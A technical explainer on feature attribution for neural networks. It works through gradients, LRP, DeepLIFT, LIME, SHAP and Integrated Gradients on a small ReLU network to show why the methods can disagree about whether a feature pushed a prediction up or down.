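# Why input features push a deep network's prediction up or down: feature attribution, the direction of a feature's effect, and causal explanation

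## What a feature's weight means, and why a deep network has no single one

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model. The model takes in a list of numbers and returns a prediction, such as the probability that a patient in intensive care will die. An attribution method gives each input a score, which is positive if the input raised that prediction and negative if it lowered it. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods over the past decade, many of them for deep neural networks, whose calculations are too long and complex for anyone to read directly.

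*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) repeats an example from the paper that introduced LIME, one of the best-known attribution methods. A model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME marks sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor uses these markings to decide whether to trust the model. Haufe and colleagues doubt that the markings can support that decision. The difficulty is easiest to see by starting with a linear model, where a positive or negative weight has a plain meaning, and then moving to a deep network, where it loses that meaning.

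### Weights and contributions in a linear model

A feature is one input to a model: a patient's age, the brightness of a pixel, or a word fragment (a token) in a text. The target is the quantity the model tries to predict. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its weight, adds up the products, and adds one more fixed number, the bias (statisticians usually say intercept):

prediction = b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn

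Training chooses the weights and bias so that predictions come close to the known targets in a set of examples. Rousseeuw (2024), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, predicts a car's horsepower with a formula of this kind: 2.466 × top speed (mph) − 13.13 × length (m) + 0.063 × engine displacement (cm³) − 206.9. The weight of length is −13.13, so an extra metre lowers the predicted horsepower by about 13, whatever the car's top speed or engine displacement. Changing the unit of length changes the size of the weight (in centimetres it would be −0.1313) but not its sign.

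The weight still leaves open what length did to the prediction for one particular car. That takes something to compare the car with. Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, illustrates the point with a student's average grade, in which each course counts in proportion to its credits. Every course has a weight, but no course has pulled the average up or down until someone picks a reference, such as the average grades of the other students in the same year. In attribution research this reference is the baseline: an input, or a set of inputs, with which the method compares the one it explains. The contribution of a feature in a linear model is then its weight times its distance from the baseline:

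contribution of feature i = wi · (xi − baseline value of feature i)

SHAP, a widely used attribution method, gives each feature this same score when the model is linear, the features are independent, and the baseline is the average of the data, according to *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the method.

A weight and a contribution can have opposite signs, because a negative weight times a negative distance from the average is positive. Rousseeuw fits a model to 1,000 real German loan applications to predict whether a loan will succeed, and the weights of the loan's duration, amount and interest rate all come out negative. The first applicant is a woman in her sixties who wants a small, short loan to buy a television. Her loan's amount and duration are below average, so both contribute positively. Only her high interest rate contributes negatively,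 and the model puts her chance of success above 90%. An applicant who saw "loan amount: positive" in such an explanation might conclude that a bigger loan would have improved the prediction, when in this model it would have made it worse.

Contributions of this kind add up to the prediction minus the prediction at the baseline, because the bias appears in both predictions and cancels, leaving the sum of the weighted distances. This property is called completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as the closest thing attribution research has to a universal target. In the sense most methods aim at, an attribution is a list of signed numbers, one for each feature, that satisfies completeness.

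### How a ReLU network changes its slopes

A deep network consists of many small units in layers. Each unit starts out like a linear model: it computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias. It then passes the result, z, through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

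A unit is active when its z is positive. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The nonlinear step is essential because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so without that step a hundred layers could compute only what one layer can.

A deep network has many weights, but none of them is the weight of a feature in the old sense. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* discusses the obvious candidates in Inception, an image-recognition network with 22 layers. The weights in the first layer leave out the effects of all the layers above. The weights in higher layers apply to quantities that the network has computed, which have no ready meaning for a person.

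The slope, or gradient, does carry over from the linear case. It is how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model the slope is the weight. In a network it comes from the chain rule of calculus, which Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write out as a sum over paths from the feature to the output. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it and the slopes of the nonlinear functions on it. The slope of a ReLU is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not, so a single inactive unit removes every path through it from the sum. A feature's slope therefore depends on which units are active for the given input.

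Two features and two units are enough to show the effect. The following small network will serve as the running example:

f(x1, x2) = 2 ReLU(x1) − 3 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

The feature x1 affects the output through two units, whose output weights are +2 and −3. At the input (0.5, 0.2), the first unit receives 0.5 and is active. The second receives 0.5 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.3 and is inactive, so the output is 1. Raising x1 to 0.6 raises the output to 1.2, a slope of +2. At the input (2, 1), both units receive 2 and are active, so the output is 4 − 6 = −2. Raising x1 to 2.1 lowers the output to −2.1, a slope of −1, even though the network's weights are the same.

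Two units can be on or off in four combinations, and in each the network reduces to an ordinary linear formula:

| Active units | Where this holds | Output | Slope for x1 | Slope for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | x1 ≤ 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | x1 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | 2x1 | +2 | 0 |
| Second only | x1 ≤ 0 and x1 + x2 > 1 | 3 − 3x1 − 3x2 | −3 | −3 |
| Both | x1 > 0 and x1 + x2 > 1 | 3 − x1 − 3x2 | −1 | −3 |

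Large ReLU networks have the same structure. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) defines an activation pattern as the on/off state of every unit in the network. All inputs that share a pattern form one flat-sided region, and inside it the network computes a single linear formula. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) works through a network for the XOR problem (deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is on) and finds three such regions, each with its own weights. So a deep network has one weight for a feature in each region. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) points out that the network learns the borders of the regions during training, along with the formulas inside them.

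At a border the output is continuous but the slope is not. In the small network, the inputs (0.5, 0.49) and (0.5, 0.51) lie on either side of the line x1 + x2 = 1. Their outputs are almost the same, 1 and 0.97, but the slope for x1 jumps from +2 to −1. In a deep network such borders can be very dense. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, reports that the number of jumps in the slope can grow exponentially with depth in the worst case, and that the slope varies so much faster than the prediction that it resembles white noise. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) presents a training criterion that enlarges the regions in which the slope provably stays the same. Networks trained in the usual way have no such guarantee, so the slope's sign at one input may not hold for an input very close by.

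### Interaction

In the border example, x1 stayed at 0.5, but its slope changed sign when x2 moved. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Interactions also appear when a feature changes by a large amount. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 takes the small network's output from 0 to 2 when x2 is 0, but from 0 to −1 when x2 is 1.

Interactions between features are the main reason attribution is hard, because they contribute an amount to the output that belongs to no single feature. Sarpong and Commey use the simplest case, a model that multiplies its two features. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1. From the baseline (0, 0), changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, and two standard methods split the credit equally. From the baseline (1, 0), where the first feature already has its final value, the second feature gets all the credit.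 Both answers are correct and account for the full change in output.

More generally, Ancona and colleagues ask whether the scores of any group of features add up to the change in output from removing that group. They prove that five common methods all meet this condition for groups of every size only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task, in which case all five give identical scores. One number per feature is not enough to record how features act together. Different methods divide these joint effects among the features differently, and a later example shows that, on the small network at (2, 1), they even give x1 scores of different signs.

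### Which output the attribution explains

The small network has one output, but a classifier has one for each class. Inception has 1,000, including "fireboat". Each class has a raw score, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, which makes the probabilities positive and sum to one. With only two classes, a single logit z is enough, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Rousseeuw's loan model has this form, and its contributions add up on the logit scale, not the probability scale.

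The probability of a class depends on the logits of all the other classes as well as its own. A feature can therefore raise the logit of "fireboat" but lower its probability, if it raises another class's logit more. An attribution is incomplete unless it specifies which output it explains, and Sarpong and Commey include this in the first item of their checklist for reporting attributions.

### Four questions that sound like one

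"Does this feature push the prediction up?" seems clear enough until someone tries to compute the answer. For the duration of a loan, it could mean any of the following:

1. **Slope.** If this loan were slightly longer and nothing else about the application changed, would the model's output rise?
2. **Contribution.** Is the model's output higher with this applicant's duration than with the baseline duration?
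3. **Association.** In the data, do borrowers repay longer loans more often than shorter ones?
4. **Causal effect.** If the bank gave this applicant more time, would she become more likely to repay?

For the woman with the television, the answer about the slope is no and the answer about the contribution is yes. Both answers concern only the model. Ancona and colleagues show how much a slope and a contribution can differ, using a model in which a person's capital after ten years equals 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. An extra dollar is better invested in the second, which has the larger slope. But if the person started with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the final capital and the second contributes $10,000.

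In a linear model, the slope and the contribution can differ in sign only when the feature lies below its baseline. In a network, they can differ even when it lies above. The small network outputs 1 at (2, 0) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Only x1 differs between the two points, so x1 has contributed +1. Yet both units are active at (2, 0), and the slope for x1 there is −1. The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* warns that a positive SHAP-style score does not mean that increasing the feature would increase the prediction. Plain gradients give the slope, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients (a method that averages slopes between the baseline and the input) give contributions.

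A model's weights are an unreliable guide to how features are associated with the target in the data. A feature's weight in a model with several features can have the opposite sign from its weight in a model with that feature alone, as Rousseeuw notes, often because the features are correlated. A model can also put weight on a feature that has no association with the target, called a suppressor variable, to cancel noise in another feature. And a feature can be associated with the target but have no weight in the model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on 25,535 participants in a US health survey to predict death within five years, and left body mass index out of the model. A version of SHAP that breaks the correlations between features before measuring their effect gave body mass index a score of zero. Another version,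 which preserves the correlations, gave it some of the credit because it is correlated with features the model uses.

Chen and colleagues think that each version suits a different purpose, and they tested this. For loan applicants who wanted to lower the risk that a model assigned to them, the version that breaks correlations picked out better features to change. The version that respects correlations was better at finding the 40 genes out of 1,000 that determined a simulated drug response. The second test favours that version, because the genes that mattered were known in advance to act through a simple sum. Still, Chen and colleagues seem right that someone studying a bank's model should use a different score from someone studying leukaemia.

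The causal question is about the world, and no standard attribution method answers it without further assumptions. As Haufe and colleagues point out, a symptom can be excellent evidence of a disease, so that changing it in the input changes the model's output, even though treating the symptom does not cure the disease. Methods for answering the causal question start from a different quantity. *CAS* (2026) proposes a score that divides up the estimated effect of an intervention, whereas SHAP divides up a prediction. The two approaches ranked the features differently on data about 5,099 people from a bonus scheme in Pennsylvania.

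Attribution methods all claim to show which features matter for a prediction, yet they give very different results. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, conclude that the methods cannot all be precise versions of the same intuitive idea. They propose designing each method to answer a specific question, much as a statistician has to know what a p-value measures before interpreting it.

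## Methods that trace the prediction back through the network

A network computes a prediction by working forwards, from the features through each layer to the output. Several of the best-known attribution methods work backwards, starting with a number at the output and passing some of it to each unit in the layer below until every feature has a score. This needs only one forward and one backward pass. Methods that test altered copies of the input have to run the network again for each copy, which makes them slow for images and large networks, as Koenen and Wright (2023) note in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*. The backward methods differ in what they pass down at each unit, and this can change the sign of a feature's score.

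### The gradient and gradient times input

The gradient method uses the chain rule to calculate slopes backward from the output to the inputs. In the small network, f(x1, x2) = 2 ReLU(x1) − 3 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), the output at (2, 1) is −2 and the slopes are −1 for x1 and −3 for x2. An active ReLU doesn't change the sign of a path, so each path's sign is the product of the signs of its weights. The sign of an input's slope depends on whether its positive paths outweigh its negative ones. Early saliency maps kept only the absolute value of the slope, which removes the distinction between positive and negative evidence, as Ancona and colleagues point out.

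Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of the feature:

score of feature i = xi · (slope for xi)

At (2, 1) the scores are −2 and −3. Both units are active there, so the network computes 3 − x1 − 3x2, and the scores are the last two terms of that formula. They add up to −5, but the output is −2. The difference is the constant term, +3, which is the second unit's bias of −1 times its output weight of −3 and isn't assigned to any feature.

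Gradient times input can leave an amount on the bias that is far larger in magnitude than the output. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a single ReLU with a bias of −10. When the feature is just below 10, the output and the feature's score are both 0. When the feature is 10.01, the output is 0.01, but the feature's score is 10.01 and the bias is left with −10.

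Multiplying by the input also amounts to choosing a baseline of zero. If a feature's value is negative, its score has the opposite sign from the slope, and if the value is zero, the score is zero however steep the slope. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, note that when black is the baseline for an image, black pixels get almost no credit, even if the object in the picture is black.

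### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes back portions of the prediction itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The number at each unit is its relevance, and the relevance of the output is the score f(x). Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs according to what each one added to its weighted sum:

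relevance passed from unit k to input i = (ai · wik / zk) · Rk

Here ai is the value of the input, wik is its weight, zk is the unit's total weighted input including the bias, and Rk is the unit's relevance. If an input feeds several units, its relevance is the sum of the amounts passed back from each of them. Bach and colleagues interpret a positive final score as evidence for the class and a negative one as evidence against it.

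At (2, 1), the output of −2 is the sum of +4 from the first unit and −6 from the second. The first unit gets (4/−2) · (−2) = +4 and passes all of it to x1, its only input. The second unit gets −6. Its sum is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so x1 gets 2/2 of the −6, x2 gets 1/2, and the bias gets −1/2. In total, x1 gets 4 − 6 = −2, x2 gets −3, and the bias gets +3.

These LRP scores equal the gradient-times-input scores. Ancona and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree when ReLUs are the only nonlinear functions in the network. They show that LRP is gradient times input with the slope of each nonlinear function replaced by the ratio of its output to its input, f(z)/z. For a ReLU, the slope and the ratio are both 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. The proof ignores ε, a small constant that LRP users add to the denominator to keep the ratio from becoming very large when a sum is near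 zero.

Bach and colleagues defined LRP by requiring each layer to have the same total relevance, apart from what the biases absorb. They also show that this requirement, called conservation, does not determine the signs of the scores. A rule that divides the prediction in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution would conserve the total, but it would give every feature the same sign as the prediction, which they consider unrealistic for many classification problems. Completeness has the same weakness, since scores can add up to the correct total and still have the wrong signs.

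### Whether a negative sum reverses the signs

In *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020) argue that LRP's ratio gives inputs the wrong sign when a unit's sum is negative. In their example, a unit receives −3, 2, 1 and −1, which add up to −1. The input that lowered the sum most gets a ratio of −3/−1 = +3, and the input that raised it most gets 2/−1 = −2. They propose dividing by the sum of the absolute values, 7, which gives these inputs about −0.43 and +0.29.

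The arithmetic is right, but in most networks the problem disappears because LRP multiplies the ratio by the unit's relevance. A hidden ReLU unit with a sum of −1 outputs 0 and adds nothing to the layer above, so its relevance is 0 and it passes nothing back, whatever the ratio. The output has no ReLU, but its relevance starts as the score itself. If the score is −1, the input of −3 gets 3 · (−1) = −3, which has the correct sign. The small network's output at (2, 1) is an example. Its sum is −2, and the first unit still got its +4.

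The signs do reverse if a unit has a negative sum and a positive output. For example, a sigmoid unit, which squeezes its sum into the range from 0 to 1, turns −1 into 0.27. Its slope there is +0.20, but LRP's factor f(z)/z is −0.27. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP gave no meaningful scores on networks with sigmoid or softplus (smoothed ReLU) units. They suspect this is because the factor becomes extremely large when the sum is near zero, which is a separate problem from the reversed sign.

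The output layer has the same problem if LRP starts from a softmax probability, because a probability is positive even when its logit is negative. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) avoids this by describing LRP as starting from the value before softmax. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze start from the output of a final layer that can include softmax. That may be why basic LRP and LIME gave some words different signs in one of their test sentences.

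Their correction fails in the case basic LRP handles well. Starting from the score of −2 at (2, 1), it gives the first unit (4/10) · (−2) = −0.8 and the second unit +1.2, so both signs are wrong. The correction is safe when the starting score is a positive probability, but not when it is a negative logit.

### Saturation and DeepLIFT

A slope describes the network only near the current input. If a feature has already had its full effect, its slope can be zero or close to zero although the feature mattered a great deal. This is saturation. An example from Shrikumar and colleagues amounts to the following network:

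y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i1 − i2)

The output rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 as the inputs grow, and stays at 1 once their sum passes 1. At (1, 1) both slopes are zero, so the gradient, gradient times input and basic LRP give both features zero. Resetting either feature to 0 leaves the output at 1, so removing features one at a time also shows no effect for either.

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in the same paper, passes back differences from a baseline. It first runs the network on the baseline and records the value of every unit. Its Rescale rule then replaces the slope of each nonlinear function with a ratio of changes, called a multiplier:

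multiplier = (output − output at the baseline) / (sum − sum at the baseline)

Multipliers combine along paths the same way slopes do, and a feature's score is its total multiplier times its distance from the baseline. In the saturated network with a baseline of (0, 0), the sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0. The ReLU's multiplier is therefore 1/2, and each feature scores +0.5.

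In the small network with the same baseline, the second unit's sum rises from −1 to 2 while its output rises from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The first unit's multiplier is 1. The score of x1 is then 2 · (2 − 3 · 2/3) = 0, and the score of x2 is 1 · (−3 · 2/3) = −2. The two scores add up to the full change in output. None of the change is assigned to the bias, which cancels as in a linear model.

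So x1 scores −2 by gradient times input and 0 by DeepLIFT. Gradient times input uses the slope as if the second unit had responded to x1 all the way from the baseline, whereas DeepLIFT's multiplier accounts for the first third of the rise, when the unit was still inactive. The network does use x1, but its DeepLIFT score is zero because, under the Rescale rule, x1 adds 4 through the first unit and subtracts 4 through the second.

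### Cancellation inside a unit

Positive and negative contributions can also cancel inside a single unit, and then the Rescale rule may miss one of them. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network that outputs the smaller of two numbers, computed as i1 − ReLU(i1 − i2). For the inputs 5 and 3, the output is 3. With a zero baseline, the Rescale rule attributes the entire output to the second input and none to the first, although the output would be 0 if either input were 0.

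Their alternative, the RevealCancel rule, splits the change in a unit's sum into a positive part P and a negative part N. It measures the effect of P twice, without N and with N, and takes the average:

effect of P = ½ [f(z0 + P) − f(z0)] + ½ [f(z0 + P + N) − f(z0 + N)]

Here f is the unit's nonlinear function and z0 is its sum at the baseline. The effect of N has the same form with the letters exchanged. Each effect is a Shapley value, the part's contribution averaged over both orders of adding the two parts. In the example, each input now scores 1.5.

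At (2, 1) both features raise the second unit's sum, so nothing cancels and the two rules agree. At (8, −4) they disagree about the sign of x1's score. The second unit's sum is 8 − 4 − 1 = 3, and the output is 16 − 9 = 7. Under the Rescale rule, the second unit's multiplier is 3/4, which gives x1 a score of −2 and x2 a score of +9. RevealCancel attributes a change of +5 in the unit's output to the positive input x1 and −2 to the negative input x2, which gives x1 a score of +1 and x2 a score of +6. Both pairs of scores add up to 7, and both come from DeepLIFT with the same network and baseline.

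Shrikumar and colleagues compared the rules on simulated DNA, where they knew the right answer. One task was to detect sequences that contained both of two short patterns. Gradient times input, the Rescale rule and Integrated Gradients sometimes gave one of the patterns a total score of zero or less, although the task required it. RevealCancel avoided this error but also gave scores to noise that had failed to activate a unit. The cleanest results came from using Rescale in the lower layers and RevealCancel in the layer near the output. This combination suits a network whose lower layers detect patterns and whose upper layer combines them, but the experiment does not show that it works best for networks in general.

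### The alpha-beta rules

LRP has its own way of separating the two parts. The alpha-beta rule divides a unit's relevance once among the inputs that raised its sum and once among those that lowered it:

relevance passed to input i = (α · share of the positive part − β · share of the negative part) · Rk

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives this form, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0. When α = 2 and β = 1, the rule divides twice the unit's relevance among the inputs that raised the sum, and the negative of that relevance among the inputs that lowered it. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) recommends this setting because it produces "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps", but that is not evidence that the signs are correct.

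Bach and colleagues originally wrote the rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1. An input's share of the negative part is one negative number divided by another, so it is always positive. In the original form with α = β = ½, an input that lowered a unit's sum therefore gets a score of the same sign as one that raised it. According to Koenen and Wright, the R package innsight keeps the constraint β = 1 − α and sets α to 0.5 by default for this rule. Two maps labelled "alpha-beta" can thus treat negative evidence in opposite ways.

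The alpha-beta rule also brings back the reversal that basic LRP avoids. Its shares are always positive, so they do not cancel the minus sign of a negative output score. At (2, 1) with α = 2 and β = 1, the first unit gets −4 although it raised the output, and the second gets +2 although it lowered the output.

### Methods that discard negative evidence

With α = 1 and β = 0, the inputs that lowered a unit's sum receive no relevance, and those that raised it share all of it. If the output score is positive, every feature ends up with a score of zero or more. This setting can be sensible when the direction of a feature's effect doesn't matter. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) uses it to measure how much a translation system relies on the original sentence and how much on the translation it has produced so far.

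Grad-CAM, a popular method for image networks, discards negative evidence at the end of its calculation. It works on the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which are grids that record how strongly the layer detected each pattern at each place in the image. Deng and colleagues describe how Grad-CAM averages the slope of the class score over each map, uses that average as the map's weight, and adds up the weighted maps. A final ReLU then sets any negative totals to zero. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, does something similar at every ReLU as it works back toward the input, setting any negative slope to zero.

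In a heatmap that shows only positive scores, a blank area may be irrelevant to the network or may be strong evidence against the class, and the reader cannot tell which. The reader also cannot tell an easy decision from a close one, or find the parts of the image whose removal would raise the score. Signed maps contain such information. Bach and colleagues applied LRP to an older type of image classifier and found that the tails of aeroplanes consistently counted against the class "aeroplane". A map restricted to positive scores would have left the tails blank. Ancona and colleagues tested the assumption that inputs contain no negative evidence, and found cases where covering the negatively scored parts raised the output.

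The positive scores are also unreliable. Deng and colleagues prove that the setting α = 1, β = 0 gives the positive inputs credit for effects that belong to the negative ones, and they consider it unsuitable for attribution. In the small network at (8, −4), the rule gives x1 all 7 points and x2 none, but the output would be −5 if x2 were 0. So x2 raised the output by 12, and the rule discards this evidence for the outcome because x2 worked by suppressing a unit with a negative output weight.

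| Method (zero baseline where needed) | x1 and x2 at (2, 1) | x1 and x2 at (8, −4) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1, −3 | −1, −3 |
| Gradient times input, basic LRP | −2, −3 | −8, +12 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 0, −2 | −2, +9 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 0, −2 | +1, +6 |
| LRP, α = 1 and β = 0 | −2, 0 | +7, 0 |

### Current use and a limit on how far methods can differ

Most of these methods date from 2013 to 2017, and researchers still use them, often in combination. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies LRP with the ε constant in the classification layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, and colours tissue red where it supports the class and blue where it contradicts it. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) describes the same rules and a γ rule that gives extra weight to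 positive connections. AttnLRP extends LRP to the transformer networks behind language models.

DeepLIFT is still used as part of DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over many baselines. Koenen and Wright apply DeepSHAP to a network that predicts daily bicycle rentals. For a day at about 8 °C, the network predicted 2,994 rentals, 1,416 fewer than its average prediction for the reference days. The scores add up to this difference, and temperature is one of the main influences. Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule loses completeness in networks that multiply quantities together, and found that it failed on recurrent networks, whose gates multiply one signal by another.

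A result from 2025 limits how far a large class of methods can move away from gradient times input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider any method that satisfies completeness for a fixed baseline, gives zero to a feature that never affects the output, and is linear, meaning that its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each. They prove that for a smooth model the scores have this form:

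scores = slopes · (input − baseline) + remainder

If the features lie between 0 and 1, the remainder is at most L · d · M / 2, where d is the number of features, M is the model's maximum curvature (how fast its slopes can change), and L measures how strongly a small change in the model affects the scores. A linear model has no curvature, so the remainder is zero and all such methods agree. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that known faults of gradient times input, such as a tendency to trace the edges in an image, may also affect every other method of this class.

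The theorem's guarantee is weak for the sign of a score. The slopes in the formula can come from any point in the input space, so if a feature's slope is positive at one point and negative at another, the formula gives two different values, and the feature's score cannot be close to both. ReLU networks are the hardest case because their slopes jump. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the theorem to them by smoothing the network and then reducing the smoothing to zero, but this makes the curvature at each jump, and therefore the bound, grow without limit. Shapley values meet all the conditions of the theorem, yet at (8, −4) they give x1 a score of +1, while gradient times input gives −8.

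## Methods that compare the input with altered versions of it

The backward methods compute their scores from a network's weights and internal values. Other methods change the input, run the model again and compare the outputs. Occlusion, LIME and the general form of SHAP use only these outputs, so they work on any model, while Integrated Gradients also uses slopes. All of them need a way to remove a feature from the input. A network needs a number in every position, so these methods usually replace the feature's value with its baseline value.

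With two features, each present or absent, four inputs are possible. For the small network, f(x1, x2) = 2 ReLU(x1) − 3 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), at the input (2, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), the outputs are:

| | x2 absent (0) | x2 present (1) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 absent (0) | 0 | 0 |
| x1 present (2) | 1 | −2 |

Increasing x1 from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1 if x2 is absent and lowers it by 2 if x2 is present. The methods combine these two effects differently, and their results differ in sign.

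### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one feature from the complete input and records the difference:

score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline value)

For image networks, the standard procedure is to slide a patch of a fixed value across the picture and score each position by the resulting change in the prediction.

At (2, 1), x1 scores −2 − 0 = −2 and x2 scores −2 − 1 = −3. The scores add up to −5, although the output is only 2 below its baseline value. Occlusion lacks completeness because it measures each feature's effect with all the others present, so an effect that needs both features counts twice.

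The opposite test starts at the baseline and adds a single feature. Adding x1 alone gives 1 − 0 = +1, and adding x2 alone gives 0.

### LIME

LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input. It makes many copies of the input with randomly chosen features absent, runs the network on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then looks for the linear formula that best predicts the outputs from which features are present. Sarpong and Commey write the task as a weighted regression, which amounts to minimising

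Σ π(z) · (f(z) − φ0 − φ1·z1 − … − φd·zd)² + penalty

Here z is a copy of the input, zi is 1 if feature i is present in the copy and 0 if not, and π(z) is the copy's weight. The penalty keeps the formula short. The coefficients φ1 to φd are the scores.

Suppose the complete input (2, 1) has weight 1, the two copies with one feature absent each have weight 1/2, and the baseline has weight 1/4. Without a penalty, the best-fitting linear formula is 4/3 − z1 − 2·z2, so x1 scores −1 and x2 scores −2. The formula predicts −1.67 for the complete input, where the network outputs −2, and 1.33 for the baseline, where the network outputs 0. No linear formula can match all four outputs, so the weights determine how large the error is on each one. If all four inputs have equal weight, the scores become −0.5 and −1.5. If the weights fall off very quickly as features are removed, the scores approach those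 of occlusion.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953, in game theory, as a way to divide a group's joint payoff among its members. In attribution, the features are the members and the change in output is the payoff. The calculation starts at the baseline and switches the features to their actual values one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when that feature is switched, averaged over all possible orders.

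The small network's two inputs can be introduced in two orders. If x1 comes first, the output goes from 0 to 1 and then to −2, so x1 gets +1 and x2 gets −3. If x2 comes first, the output stays at 0 and then falls to −2, so x2 gets 0 and x1 gets −2. Averaging over the two orders gives −0.5 for x1 and −1.5 for x2.

With d features, many orders share the same step, and grouping them gives the usual formula:

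score of feature i = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of features that do not include i. The value v(S) is the output when the features in S are present and the rest are absent, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factor in front is the fraction of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Shapley proved that, once v is fixed, only this formula satisfies four axioms: completeness, linearity, symmetry (two features that make the same difference to every set get the same score) and the dummy axiom (a feature that makes no difference to any set gets zero).

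An exact calculation needs v for all 2^d sets, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. One remedy is to sample random orders. KernelSHAP, which came with the original SHAP paper, uses LIME's regression with no penalty and a particular set of weights:

π(z) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

Here k is the number of features present and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. The weight is infinite when all the features are present or all are absent, so the formula must match the model exactly in both cases. For the small network, φ0 is therefore 0 and the two scores must add up to −2. Scores of −0.5 and −1.5 fit the remaining two outputs best, and these are again the Shapley values.

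### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients to avoid the problem of saturation. The method moves all the features together in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the slopes on the way:

score of feature i = (xi − baseline value) · average slope for xi along the line

In symbols, with x′ for the baseline and α running from 0 to 1:

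IGi = (xi − x′i) · ∫ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The scores satisfy completeness because, at each point on the line, the output changes at a rate equal to each feature's slope times its distance, summed over all features. Adding up these rates along the whole line gives the total change in output.

For the small network, the line runs through the points (2α, α). The second unit's sum on this line is 3α − 1, so the unit switches on at α = 1/3. The slope for x1 is +2 on the first third of the line and −1 on the rest, which averages to zero, so x1 scores 0. The slope for x2 is 0 on the first third and −3 on the rest, which averages to −2, so x2 scores −2.

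DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same scores. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit's sum changes at a constant rate along the line, so the unit's average slope equals the ratio of changes that Rescale uses. In deeper networks this rate varies, so the two methods can differ.

In practice, a program adds up the slopes at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check that the scores add up to the correct total and to use more points if they don't.

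### How one interaction changes the sign

All these scores for x1 follow from the same breakdown of the output. Adding x1 alone contributes +1 and adding x2 alone contributes 0, but adding both gives −2. The missing −3 is the interaction, which appears only when both features are present:

interaction = f(2, 1) − f(2, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) = −2 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −3

Each method gives x1 its own +1 plus some fraction of the −3:

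| Method | Fraction of the interaction given to x1 | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the feature alone | none | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/3 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
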